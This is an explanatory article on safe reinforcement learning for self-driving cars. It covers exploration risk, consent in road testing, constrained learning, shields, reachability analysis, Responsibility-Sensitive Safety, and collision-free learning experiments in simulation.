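# Safe robot learning near people on the road: exploration risk, early failures and trust in self-driving cars

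## How a car learns, and who is exposed while it does

Safe robot learning is the area of robotics and machine learning that studies how a machine can improve through experience without doing unacceptable harm in the process. On public roads the machine is a self-driving car, and the people it could hurt include its passengers, other drivers and pedestrians. The errors a car makes while learning raise two main concerns. They can injure people, and they can lead people to keep refusing the system even after it has become good.

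### A left turn, learned by trial

In an unprotected left turn, the car must cross oncoming traffic with no green arrow to hold that traffic back. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes this as one of the most challenging manoeuvres in city driving. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019), a study from Honda's American research institute, treats it as a learning problem. Every 0.2 seconds, the car observes the traffic up to 100 m away in either direction and either waits or goes with an acceleration of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². At the end of the attempt it receives a score, called the reward, of +1 for getting through, minus 0.1 for every 0.2-second step in which another vehicle brakes. A completed turn that makes an oncoming driver brake for one second therefore scores 0.5, and one that forces two seconds of braking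 scores 0.

The rule by which the car chooses an action in each situation is its policy. Reinforcement learning means learning a policy by trying actions and being scored on the results. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the goal as choosing the policy π that maximises the expected sum of rewards:

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action the car takes, R is the reward, and E is an average over everything the traffic might do. For the left turn, a neural network estimates how much reward each of the four actions will eventually bring. The car takes the action with the highest estimate, and the learning program then corrects the estimates based on what happened. Isele and colleagues ran this process for 20,000 simulated turns.

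The choice of reward strongly affects how a car learns to drive. When Isele and colleagues penalized braking to keep traffic smooth, the best place to cross was at the front of the gap between two cars, close behind the one that had just passed. When they rewarded distance to other vehicles instead, the best place moved to the middle of the gap. Both are reasonable ways to turn left, but a pedestrian or an oncoming driver would experience them quite differently.

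### Why the car cannot simply try things

Exploration means acting to learn, at the risk of a worse result now. Without it, the car would stick with whatever first seemed to work. If its first attempts to go ended badly, its estimates for all three "go" actions would fall below its estimate for waiting, and it would wait at the line forever, never learning that it could get through in a longer gap. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls exploration indispensable for this reason, but says it inherently involves unsafe behaviour.

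The simplest way for a car to explore is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one in a fixed share of cases. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this method simplistic. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and picks at random 10% of the time, so that it averages one random choice a second. Entering a junction from a standstill takes about five seconds, judging by the human drivers on whom Isele and colleagues based their figures. One turn would therefore contain about five random choices, and the chance of a turn with none is roughly 0.5%.

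Many of those choices would do no harm, since a tenth of a second of slightly wrong acceleration hardly moves a car. But the decision to go commits the car, and three of the four actions are versions of "go". If all four are equally likely to be picked at random, a car whose policy was to wait would pull out after about 1.3 seconds on average, whatever was coming.

Crashes during trial-and-error learning are harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a road. Isele and colleagues call trial and error inappropriate for physical systems whose failures have real consequences. They trained only in simulation and then checked the result on a car in Mountain View, California. The amount of practice adds to the problem. A crash rate of one in a hundred would mean 200 crashes over 20,000 turns, and learners can do much worse than that. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), simulated cars that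 had finished their training still collided at between about 20% and 63% of junctions held back for testing, depending on the reward and the density of traffic.

Safe exploration keeps harm below a stated level during learning as well as after it. Isele and colleagues count a policy as safe if the probability that it brings the car into a danger state at any step of an attempt is less than a number δ, and they require the car's policy to meet this condition throughout training. If δ is one in a thousand, 20,000 turns could still include about twenty dangerous ones. One way to enforce such a limit is a shield, a separate check that blocks or replaces dangerous actions before the car carries them out. The level of safety a shield can guarantee depends on what its designers assume about other drivers.

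### Time to collision

Crashes are too rare and too harmful to serve as the only measure of danger, so researchers often use time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. In the simplest case, it is the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a 20 m gap closing at 10 m/s gives 2 seconds. A near miss is an encounter without contact in which the time to collision falls below a set limit, often one second.

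A car approaching a stationary one at 10 m/s with a time to collision of 2 seconds is 20 m away. If its driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7.6 m/s², the hardest braking in the simulated traffic of *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, the car travels 10 m before braking and 6.6 m while braking, so it stops 3.4 m short. With a time to collision of 1 second, the car covers the entire 10 m gap before the driver starts to brake.

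Time to collision also works as a training signal. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for a low time to collision among the rewards in use. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses a penalty that grows as time to collision falls below a threshold, plus a flat penalty of 50 points for a crash. However, the measure can miss dangerous tailgating. Two cars driving five metres apart at the same motorway speed have no finite time to collision, because the gap is not closing.

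### Three activities that go by the name of exploration

Researchers apply the word to activities that put different people at risk.

When a car tries uncertain actions during training on a real road, the usual safeguard is a safety driver, a person in the car who takes control when the system errs. This is called a takeover. AustriaTech's *Code of Practice* for tests on Austrian public roads applies only where a test driver can take control at any time. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a vehicle that learned as it drove behaved highly randomly for its first 10,000 steps, with frequent takeovers. Passengers have no reason to be aboard at that stage, but other drivers and pedestrians may be close enough to be hit.

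By taking the job, the safety driver has agreed to the risk more clearly than anyone else. The driver's share of responsibility is less clear. The UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) describes trials in which the safety driver is understood to have full responsibility. The government's *Code of Practice* for such trials says that responsibility for conducting them safely always rests with the organisers. The two may be compatible if the driver is responsible for the next few seconds of driving, and the organisers for the decision to put that driver on that road with that software.

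**Probing another person's intentions.** A probe is a small manoeuvre that a car makes to find out how another road user will react. When turning left, the car might creep forward half a metre to see whether the oncoming driver slows down. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018) uses a lane change as its example. If the robot car starts to move over, a conservative driver in the next lane slows down, while an aggressive one may accelerate to keep it out. If the robot car waits, the other driver holds a steady speed and the car learns nothing about which type of driver it is dealing with.

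The car's policy may be complete by this point, but the car still lacks information about one stranger. That stranger bears most of the added risk, has not agreed to the test and may not notice it. Any passenger shares the danger. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study said they felt unsafe when the robot car changed lanes so close that they had no time to react.

Developers may send a trained system into conditions it has not met, such as a new city, heavy snow, or the same streets without a safety driver. The car takes no deliberately random actions, but a policy that worked before may no longer work. Waymo, the Alphabet company that operates robotaxis (self-driving cars that carry paying passengers), maintains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that nothing can replace such driving. It has an interest in that conclusion, but it plausibly argues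 that driving with no human in the car reveals situations that simulations and human supervisors may hide. A safety driver who takes over early also prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done.

This exposes passengers and everyone outside the car, with nobody at the wheel to correct a mistake. Staff elsewhere can still provide remote assistance by answering queries from a driverless car or suggesting what it should do. This helps when a car is stuck behind a parked lorry, but is of little use when a collision is two seconds away. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The original versions do not address remote assistance, according to *Activities for 2026 and beyond*, a work plan from ADS IWG, the UN's working group on automated driving.

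A company can also begin this kind of exploration gradually, without planning to. In its 2022 paper, the UK Government warns that a trial may effectively become a deployment once its organisers remove the safety driver, add many more cars or start to carry customers, and it recommends renewed safety assessments when that happens. In a staged deployment, by contrast, the operator deliberately widens the system's use in steps, taking each one only if the results of the previous step allow it.

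### Consent

Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, treat road testing as research on the public and ask what research ethics would require. Riders can give informed consent before they get into a test car, but no company can feasibly obtain it from everyone the car might meet. Goedicke and colleagues compare this to emergency medicine, where researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient for consent and review boards instead require them to consult the community and publish the results. For cars, approval by a public authority could serve a similar purpose, provided companies share enough data for the authority to know what it is approving. They concede that this is an imperfect proxy for consent.

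In road tests of self-driving cars, as Goedicke and colleagues point out, the people nearby bear the risk while the company collects most of the knowledge. Pedestrians are not asked about learner drivers either, which seems to count against any demand for individual consent. But a learner's mistakes are limited to one driver, who shares the danger.

Learner drivers in Britain display L-plates, and self-driving cars could be labelled too. The UK Government's 2022 paper argues that people have a right to know what sort of agent they share the road with, and cites a survey in which 86% of UK respondents agreed that it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself. But it also notes that a label can shift the duty of care onto everyone else, and that developers worry people will behave differently around a marked car or exploit its caution.

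### Learning while driving, and retraining between updates

A car that learns while driving may change its policy during a journey. Alternatively, the car can keep its policy fixed on the road and record what happens. Engineers then retrain the policy elsewhere, test the new version and send it to every car. Waymo describes a cycle of this kind and has compared its updates to giving one car a driving lesson that teaches the whole fleet (Waymo, 2023).

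Retraining on recorded driving keeps random actions off the public road, but recordings show only what followed from actions that somebody took. The Register's *Waymo presents ChauffeurNet, a neural net designed to copy human driving* (2018) describes an early network that learned from 60 days of real driving but could not cope with more complex scenarios it had not seen. Replaying the recordings as a simulation does not solve this, because the recorded traffic does not react to the car. A simulator in which other vehicles react is a better substitute for real driving, and the car can repeatedly try dangerous moves in it, such as pulling out in front of a lorry. Waymo says such simulators are what allow it to use reinforcement learning.

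Whether cars learn individually or through fleet updates affects how errors spread among the cars that people on the street encounter. A car that learns on its own can pick up a bad habit that other cars don't have, whereas a faulty update gives the same habit to the whole fleet. But engineers can test an update before releasing it, which they can't do with a policy the car has yet to learn on the road.

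By early 2021, UN regulators had raised continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to fleets, as an unresolved issue, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation. In *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules, recommends that AI software updates not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. A car that learns as it drives would presumably need recertification each time its learning significantly changed a certified function.

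### Trust that matches the system

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is. If a car under test handles 99 left turns in 100, a safety driver trusts it too much if they stop watching and too little if they take over at every junction. The right amount of trust changes as a system learns. Suppose a robotaxi gets one turn in ten wrong in March and one in a thousand by September. A rider who gives up on it in March is right to do so. By September her estimate of its failure rate is a hundred times too high, but like the car that stopped trying to go, she no longer gets the first-hand experience that would correct it.

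Experiments have yet to settle whether early errors damage trust in this lasting way, but policymakers already treat trust as decisive. In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, calls trust the key factor for the sustained deployment and broader use of automated vehicles. That judgement comes from an expert roundtable, not a measurement of who adopts the cars and why. In its 2022 paper, the UK Government expects that better average safety will not earn trust if people blame the remaining crashes on faceless technology companies or lax regulation. If the public comes to see these cars as it sees trains or aircraft, it could expect them to be a hundred times safer than human driving.

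The errors that injure people can differ from those that reduce trust. A car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag may hurt nobody and still lose a passenger's trust. A near miss doesn't reduce trust if no one notices it. Driving more timidly does not reliably improve both safety and trust. The same UK paper assumes that confusion over the cars' "often ultra-cautious manoeuvres" contributed to some of the low-speed crashes blamed on human drivers.

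## What mathematical guarantees promise during learning

A mathematical guarantee about a learning car is a proof that harm stays below a given limit as long as the car, the road and the people on it behave as a given model allows. A correct proof covers every situation in the model, including those nobody has tested, but it cannot show that real traffic fits the model.

One argument for proving that a self-driving car is safe is that measuring its safety would take too much driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and assume that society will expect machines to do a thousand times better. Showing this by driving alone would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. They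 work at Mobileye, which sells driving systems, and they use the argument to recommend their own safety model. But the argument is especially strong for a car that learns, because its policy may change before a test of that policy is complete.

### A budget for collisions

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward and adds a second score, the cost, which might be 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise. In slightly simplified notation, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, write the problem as:

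maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

R(π) is policy π's average total reward per episode, such as one attempted left turn. C(π) is the policy's average total cost per episode, and d is the budget for that cost.

A budget of 0.01 collisions per episode permits 100 collisions over 10,000 episodes. The budget limits only the average, so the collisions may be distributed very unevenly, and all 100 could involve cyclists at the same junction. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give an example with a budget of 0.5 in which the best policy chooses at random between two actions, one of which an ordinary shield would block outright.

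The figure of 100 also depends on the car meeting its budget from the first episode, which many algorithms do not guarantee. The widely used Lagrangian methods turn the cost into a penalty. The learning program maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), raising the weight λ when the measured cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under, so the weight grows only after the car has had too many collisions. If the collision rate started at 20% and fell steadily to 1% over 10,000 episodes, the car would finish within its budget but would have had about 1,050 collisions during training. According to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, these methods do not formally guarantee safety during training or in the finished policy. Used alone, they are suited to training where collisions are acceptable, as in a simulator.

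*PROSH* is meant to enforce the budget from the start. The program tracks how much expected cost the car may still incur. A learned model, the critic, estimates the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. If the car's intended action would exceed the remaining budget, the program randomly substitutes the action with the lowest estimate, often enough to keep the expected cost within the budget. Suppose the remaining budget is 0.10, the intended action has an expected cost of 0.30, and the safest action has an expected cost of 0.05. The car may then take the intended action one time in five, since 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

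This approach has a proven upper bound on expected cost that holds throughout training, but how high the bound is depends on the critic's accuracy. This is a problem for self-driving cars because a critic with no data on collisions with pedestrians has little basis for estimating how likely they are, and it has the least data at the start of training, when the car's behaviour is most erratic.

### Shields

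For a classic shield, the designers write a model of the traffic in advance, and a program uses it to work out which actions are too risky. The car therefore does not have to discover danger by experience.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this works. The designers list the situations that could arise, keeping only the features that matter for safety. For a left turn, they would include the positions and speeds of the cars but not their colours. For each situation s and action a, they state the probability P(s′ | s, a) of every situation s′ that could come next. They also define which situations count as violations and set a threshold δ for acceptable risk. The program then computes:

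risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

The sum runs over every possible next situation s′, and p(s′) is the probability of a later violation if the car drives as safely as possible from s′ onwards.

Suppose that when the car pulls out, the oncoming driver slows down with probability 0.9. If the driver slows, the car can complete the turn safely. If not, even the best evasive driving ends in a collision 30% of the time. The risk of pulling out is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits the turn and one with a threshold of 0.01 does not.

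The program stores these risks before training starts. A pre-shield removes every action above the risk threshold before the car chooses. A post-shield lets the car choose first and intervenes only if the action is too risky, usually by substituting a safe one such as braking. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a gentler correction called projection, which substitutes the safe action closest to the one chosen. If the car tried to pull out at 1.5 m/s² and the highest safe acceleration was 1.0 m/s², it would pull out at 1.0 m/s².

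A useful shield has to act well before the collision. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step, and from there even braking leads to a collision within two steps. The shield therefore has to block "keep speed" at position 3.

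Sometimes every available action exceeds the risk threshold. Rieder and colleagues call such a state dangerous, and their shield then permits only the least risky action. The car may still escape, but its risk is no longer below the promised level. A shield that tolerates some risk will occasionally let the car reach a dangerous state through bad luck alone.

Small risks also add up. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If each carried a 0.001 risk of a violation, the expected number would be 36 per hour. Real driving would produce far fewer, because most moments on a road carry much less risk than the limit, but the limit does not guarantee that. Keeping the expected number to one violation in a million hours would require an average risk per decision of about 0.00000000003. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate a probability that small from observations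 of drivers.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) sets one limit on the risk that accumulates over a whole run. Its shield tracks how much of the permitted probability of a violation is left, and allows a choice only if the worst-case expected probability of a later violation stays within that amount. A car that takes a risk now can therefore take less risk later. The guarantee covers the run as defined, so the designers must still decide whether a run is one turn, one journey or a year of driving.

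Hamel-De le Court and colleagues are mainly concerned that the probabilities in the model are usually unknown. Suppose a car has met 300 oncoming drivers and all of them slowed down. The simplest estimate of the chance that the next one won't slow down is zero, and a shield built on that estimate would let the car pull out in front of anyone. But if 1% of drivers didn't slow down, all 300 would still do so about 5% of the time. The researchers therefore compute a range for each probability and build the shield for the worst values in the range. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence, and the shield becomes less restrictive as data accumulate. In their experiments, shields built on single estimates could violate the safety requirement.

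The data must come from earlier driving or a simulator and must represent the road where the car will learn. Data from three hundred drivers in a quiet suburb on dry mornings do little to predict how people drive when leaving a stadium in the rain. The statistical confidence accounts for errors from having too few observations, but not for errors from observing people unlike those the car will meet.

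Other recent work deals with gaps between the model and the car's actual circumstances. Some shields check only the next step or two so that they don't need a full model. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, illustrate the danger with a traffic light. Accelerating towards a green light may be safe at that moment but leave too little room to stop when it turns red. Their shield estimates the safety of a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next intersection, although they assume correct safety rules and noise-free sensors. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, designs shields for sensor readings that arrive late. A car at 15 m/s travels 3 m during a 0.2-second delay, so a shield that treats the last reading as current uses the wrong position for the car.

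Shields are not yet routinely used in cars that learn. Pranger and Könighofer say that despite a well-developed theory, shielding has seen limited use in reinforcement learning, partly because building the models takes expertise and effort. They offer software to make shielding easier and demonstrate it in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square. Jin and colleagues also use grids, as do Ascari and colleagues, while Cano Córdoba puts shields into cars in a driving simulator. The next section covers experiments on how many collisions shielded learners have.

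### Staying where a crash is still avoidable

Reachability analysis starts from the physics of the vehicle. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, describe a robot's motion by the equation

ẋ = f(x, u, d)

Here x is the robot's state, which for a car would include position and speed, and ẋ is its rate of change. The robot controls u, for example by braking. The disturbance d is whatever the designers cannot predict, such as wind or a slippery surface. They do not need to know its value, but they must give a range that contains it.

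The analysis then treats safety as a game between a player who picks the controls and an opponent who picks the worst disturbance in the range. The safe set contains every state from which the player can avoid a collision indefinitely, whatever the opponent does.

If a car approaching a stationary lorry can brake at between 3 and 4 m/s², depending on the road surface, the worst case is 3 m/s², and the car needs v²/6 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s, or 37.5 m at 15 m/s. While the gap is larger than this, the learning algorithm may try any action, including accelerating. When the gap shrinks to v²/6, the safety controller overrides the algorithm and brakes. This suits exploration well because the controller intervenes only at the edge of the safe set.

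The guarantee holds only if the car's real braking falls within the assumed range. If ice cuts the braking to 2 m/s², the car needs about 56 m to stop. It would still begin braking at 37.5 m, as the calculation requires, and hit the lorry at about 31 km/h. The designers could assume worse brakes, but a wider range would shrink the safe set and leave the car less room to learn. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a difficult trade-off for any safety analysis that relies on a model.

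They adjust the range as the robot moves. A statistical model compares the predicted motion with the observed motion, and the range narrows where the two agree. If new observations contradict the model, the safety controller takes over even if the robot is still inside the safe set. They tested this on a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, while it learned to fly up and down close to the ground. It learned without crashing, and when they switched on a fan that the model did not include, it retreated from the area. Without this check on the model, the same kind of disturbance could drive the aircraft into the ground.

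A quadrotor moving vertically is much simpler to analyze than a car at a junction, because the computation grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe the state. With 100 possible values for each quantity, a position and a speed give 10,000 combinations. Adding the position and speed of one other car gives 100 million, and adding a third car gives a trillion. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this and point to methods that split large systems into smaller, loosely connected ones. Traffic can't always be split this way, because one driver's braking affects everyone behind.

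Control barrier functions offer a related way of keeping a system inside a safe set. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. For the car and the lorry, h could be the spare distance, which is the gap minus v²/6. The controller must then choose actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the spare distance changes and α sets how fast the car may use it up. With α equal to 1 per second and a speed of 15 m/s, a car with 15 m to spare may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 5 m to spare it must brake at 2 m/s² or harder, and with nothing to spare it must brake at the full 3 m/s². The braking builds up gradually, which is easier on passengers than a sudden override. It still relies on brakes that deliver 3 m/s².

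Finding a suitable barrier function h is easy for one lorry but hard for a busy junction. Reachability analysis can help, as in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022).

### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. Its common-sense rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where visibility is limited.

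For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they imagine a bad but plausible sequence. The car in front brakes hard. The following car takes a response time ρ to react, and might even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes at a rate it can be sure of achieving. The minimum safe distance is:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b_r is the braking the rear car can be relied on to achieve, and b_f is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

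Two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 7.5 m at its original speed and another 0.25 m because it is accelerating. It is then travelling at 16 m/s and needs 32 m to stop. The front car needs about 14.06 m. The minimum distance between them is therefore 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 m.

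RSS detects tailgating that time to collision misses, because it classifies any gap below 25.7 m in this example as dangerous, whether or not the gap is closing. After the response time, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. Their proof considers each dangerous moment of the journey in turn. The car starts with a safe gap, and when the gap first becomes unsafe, the formula leaves just enough room for the required response. That response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car that may not move off until the gap is safe, so the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a formal version of RSS, with a proof in a computer theorem prover that the longitudinal rules prevent collisions.

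The proof does not depend on how the car chooses its actions, so a car can learn while staying within the RSS limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) trains an autonomous highway driver with a safe-distance rule of this kind, applied to vehicles both ahead and behind. RSS can also be used to classify driving situations as safe or dangerous, as in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

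The most obvious weak point is b_f, because the following car cannot predict how hard the car in front will brake. If that car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 11.25 m, and in the worst case the following car hits it at about 17 km/h despite having obeyed the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that the proof fails in this case.

A larger b_f closes the gap in the proof but requires cars to keep a longer distance. If the car in front might stop instantly, the last term of the formula disappears and the minimum distance rises from 25.7 m to 39.75 m. Every moving car then counts as a stationary obstacle, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say does not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set these values, which would make the assumptions about other drivers a public decision. That seems right, since the choice determines how much risk other people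 bear.

*Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* points out a second weakness: RSS does not cover cases where the car behind has the better brakes. For example, a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² might be following a lorry at 15 m/s that can brake at only 5 m/s². If the car reacts instantly, the RSS formula gives a minimum distance of 2.5 m, because it compares only where the two would stop. But if both brake as hard as they can, the car closes in by about 4.2 m before its speed drops to the lorry's, so from 2.5 m it would hit the lorry while both were still moving.

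RSS also does not guarantee that a car will never crash. A car in the middle lane with traffic on every side cannot stop another car from swerving into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. They aim for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a related method that predicts where other road users could go but leaves out behaviour for which they alone would be to blame. This may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but for a child who runs into the road, it matters much more whether the car could have stopped.

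### People who do not behave as modelled

All the guarantees above depend on numbers that describe how people behave, such as the 0.9 probability that an oncoming driver slows down or the 8 m/s² at which the driver in front might brake. Engineers can't test the next stranger the car will meet the way they can test a car's brakes on a track.

One response is to assume the worst case, in which people may run in any direction. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 6 m after two seconds. On a street with people along both pavements, circles of that radius around them cover the whole road, and a car that must stay out of all of them cannot move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The stationary car meets its safety requirement but is useless as transport, and it may not be safe, since a car that stops for no visible reason can surprise the driver behind. Shalev-Shwartz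 and colleagues similarly expect overly defensive driving to confuse human drivers and block traffic.

Shields can produce a milder version of the same problem. Jin and colleagues warn that a robot whose shield acts only at the last moment may swing back and forth at the edge of the safe region, or get stuck and never finish its task. Their method simulates several steps ahead to find safe actions that help the robot make progress, but it cannot help when waiting is the only safe action under the model. A robot can also reduce excess caution by probing to find out what people will do, an approach with its own experiments and risks.

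Alternatively, designers can replace the worst case with a learned prediction. Most pedestrians walk towards a destination by a fairly direct route, and a car that relies on this can pass them without stopping. But the model may assign high probability to a wrong prediction. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who walks around a coffee spill that is missing from the robot's model. The model predicts a straight path, and the person steps out of it towards the robot.

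Their method widens the prediction when a person behaves unexpectedly. It starts with a standard model of approximately rational choice:

P(u | x) = e^(βQ(x, u)) / Σ e^(βQ(x, u′))

This is the probability that a person in position x makes the movement u. Q measures how well a movement serves the person's presumed goal, and the sum covers all the movements u′ they could make. When β is large, the model predicts that the person will almost certainly take the best route. When β is zero, every movement is equally likely. Researchers usually treat β as a measure of the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how far the robot should trust its own model. Someone avoiding a spill, for example, is behaving sensibly, but the model doesn't account for the spill.

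After each observed movement, the robot updates the probability of each value of β by Bayes' rule. Suppose β can only be 10 or 0.05, with equal probability at first, and the only possible movements are straight ahead, with Q = 0, and sideways, with Q = −1. After four steps straight ahead, the probability that β is 10 rises to about 94%. One step sideways then cuts it to about 0.1%, because such a step is almost impossible if β is 10 but ordinary if β is 0.05. Trust in the model therefore builds slowly but drops sharply after one clear surprise, at which point the prediction spreads out in all directions and the robot leaves more room.

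Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, which rejected any planned position with more than a 1% chance of collision. When people walked straight to a known goal, adjusting β made little difference. With the spill in the way, the quadcopter that adjusted β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than versions with β fixed at 10 or 0.05. When people turned towards a goal missing from the quadcopter's model, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that adjusted β was several seconds faster.

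Conditions in that room were very different from those on a road. The quadcopter flew at up to 0.25 m/s around one person walking at about 1 m/s. The method assumes that people do not react to the robot, and the replayed walkers could not have reacted. It also estimates the risk of a whole planned route from its single most dangerous moment. A route with five separate moments of 1% risk each would pass the test, although the total risk could be close to 5%. Fisac and colleagues accept that this is optimistic and rely on the robot to keep revising its plan. A slow quadcopter usually has time to do so, but a car at 15 m/s has too little time when a pedestrian is 10 m ahead.

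*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) aims to speed up the method's calculations, which would help a car respond sooner to unexpected movements. But the car still has to observe such a movement before it widens its prediction, so it would not predict a pedestrian's unexpected first step off the kerb. And on a street where many people behave unpredictably at once, the widened predictions would again cover the whole road and the car would stop.

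## Experiments in which a car learns by trial, in simulators and on real vehicles

In a learning experiment, a car makes its own mistakes and researchers count them. Both the collisions or takeovers during learning and the failures of the finished policy matter to the people around the car, and a method can do well on one count and badly on the other. Most of this research takes place in simulators, and the few trials on real vehicles depend on a person who is ready to take control.

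### Learning without collisions in a simulator

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zoon, 2021), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested two kinds of shield on a learning car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the easier task, the car had to stay on a straight, empty road. In the harder one, it shared a single lane with cars driven by CARLA's autopilot. The car chose a new action every 1.5 seconds. At first it chose every action at random, but the share of random choices fell steadily to zero by 65% of the way through training.

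One shield predicted where each action would lead and rejected any with an unsafe result. The other allowed only actions within a limited range of what a cautious, rule-based driver would do. In both versions, the learner ranked its actions by preference, and the shield selected the highest-ranked one that passed its safety check.

With either shield, the car had no collisions in five training runs on each task. Zoon estimates that without a shield, the same learner would have crashed within a few hundred metres at best. On the road with traffic, the policy trained without a shield still had about one collision every 5 km after training. The policies trained with a shield had none in their tests, even after Zoon removed it. They averaged 6.0 m/s against the unshielded policy's 5.5 m/s, a difference Zoon considers too small to mean much. On the empty road, the learner eventually drove more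 than twice as fast as the cautious driver that had supervised it.

Isele and colleagues also had no collisions in training, in a harder situation, the unprotected left turn. Before each move, their program predicts the path of every approaching car, assuming it will keep its present speed. It draws a band around each predicted position and widens the band with every step into the future, based on measured prediction errors. The program forbids any acceleration that would make the learning car overlap a band before clearing the junction, but it always allows the car to wait. Over 20,000 simulated turns, the learner whose goal was to keep its distance never came closer than 4 m to another vehicle. After about 7,000 turns it rarely came within 10 m, although it also ran out of time more often.

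Learning helped beyond what the safety check provided, since a fixed rule that left a larger margin performed much worse than the learned policies. In light traffic, the policy trained to keep its distance often waited a little after the program had declared the turn safe, but in heavy traffic it tended to go as soon as a gap opened.

The mathematical guarantee behind this method is far weaker than its result in simulation. Isele and colleagues limit the chance that an approaching car strays beyond its band on the dangerous side to 1/(2k²), where k is the width of the band in standard deviations. They aimed for a k of 6, which gives a limit of about 1.4% per approaching car and attempt. With one approaching car per turn, the formula would allow about 280 departures from the band in 20,000 turns. A departure need not lead to a collision, and the formula has to hold even for very erratic drivers,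 whereas the simulated drivers followed a standard car-following model with small random imperfections.

Zero collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If no collisions occur in n attempts, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 20,000 turns are compatible with one collision in about 6,700 turns. At that rate, a driver making two such turns a day would crash about every nine years. Zoon's five runs in traffic, each of 1,000 attempts lasting up to 30 seconds, total at most 42 hours, which is compatible with one collision every 14 hours.

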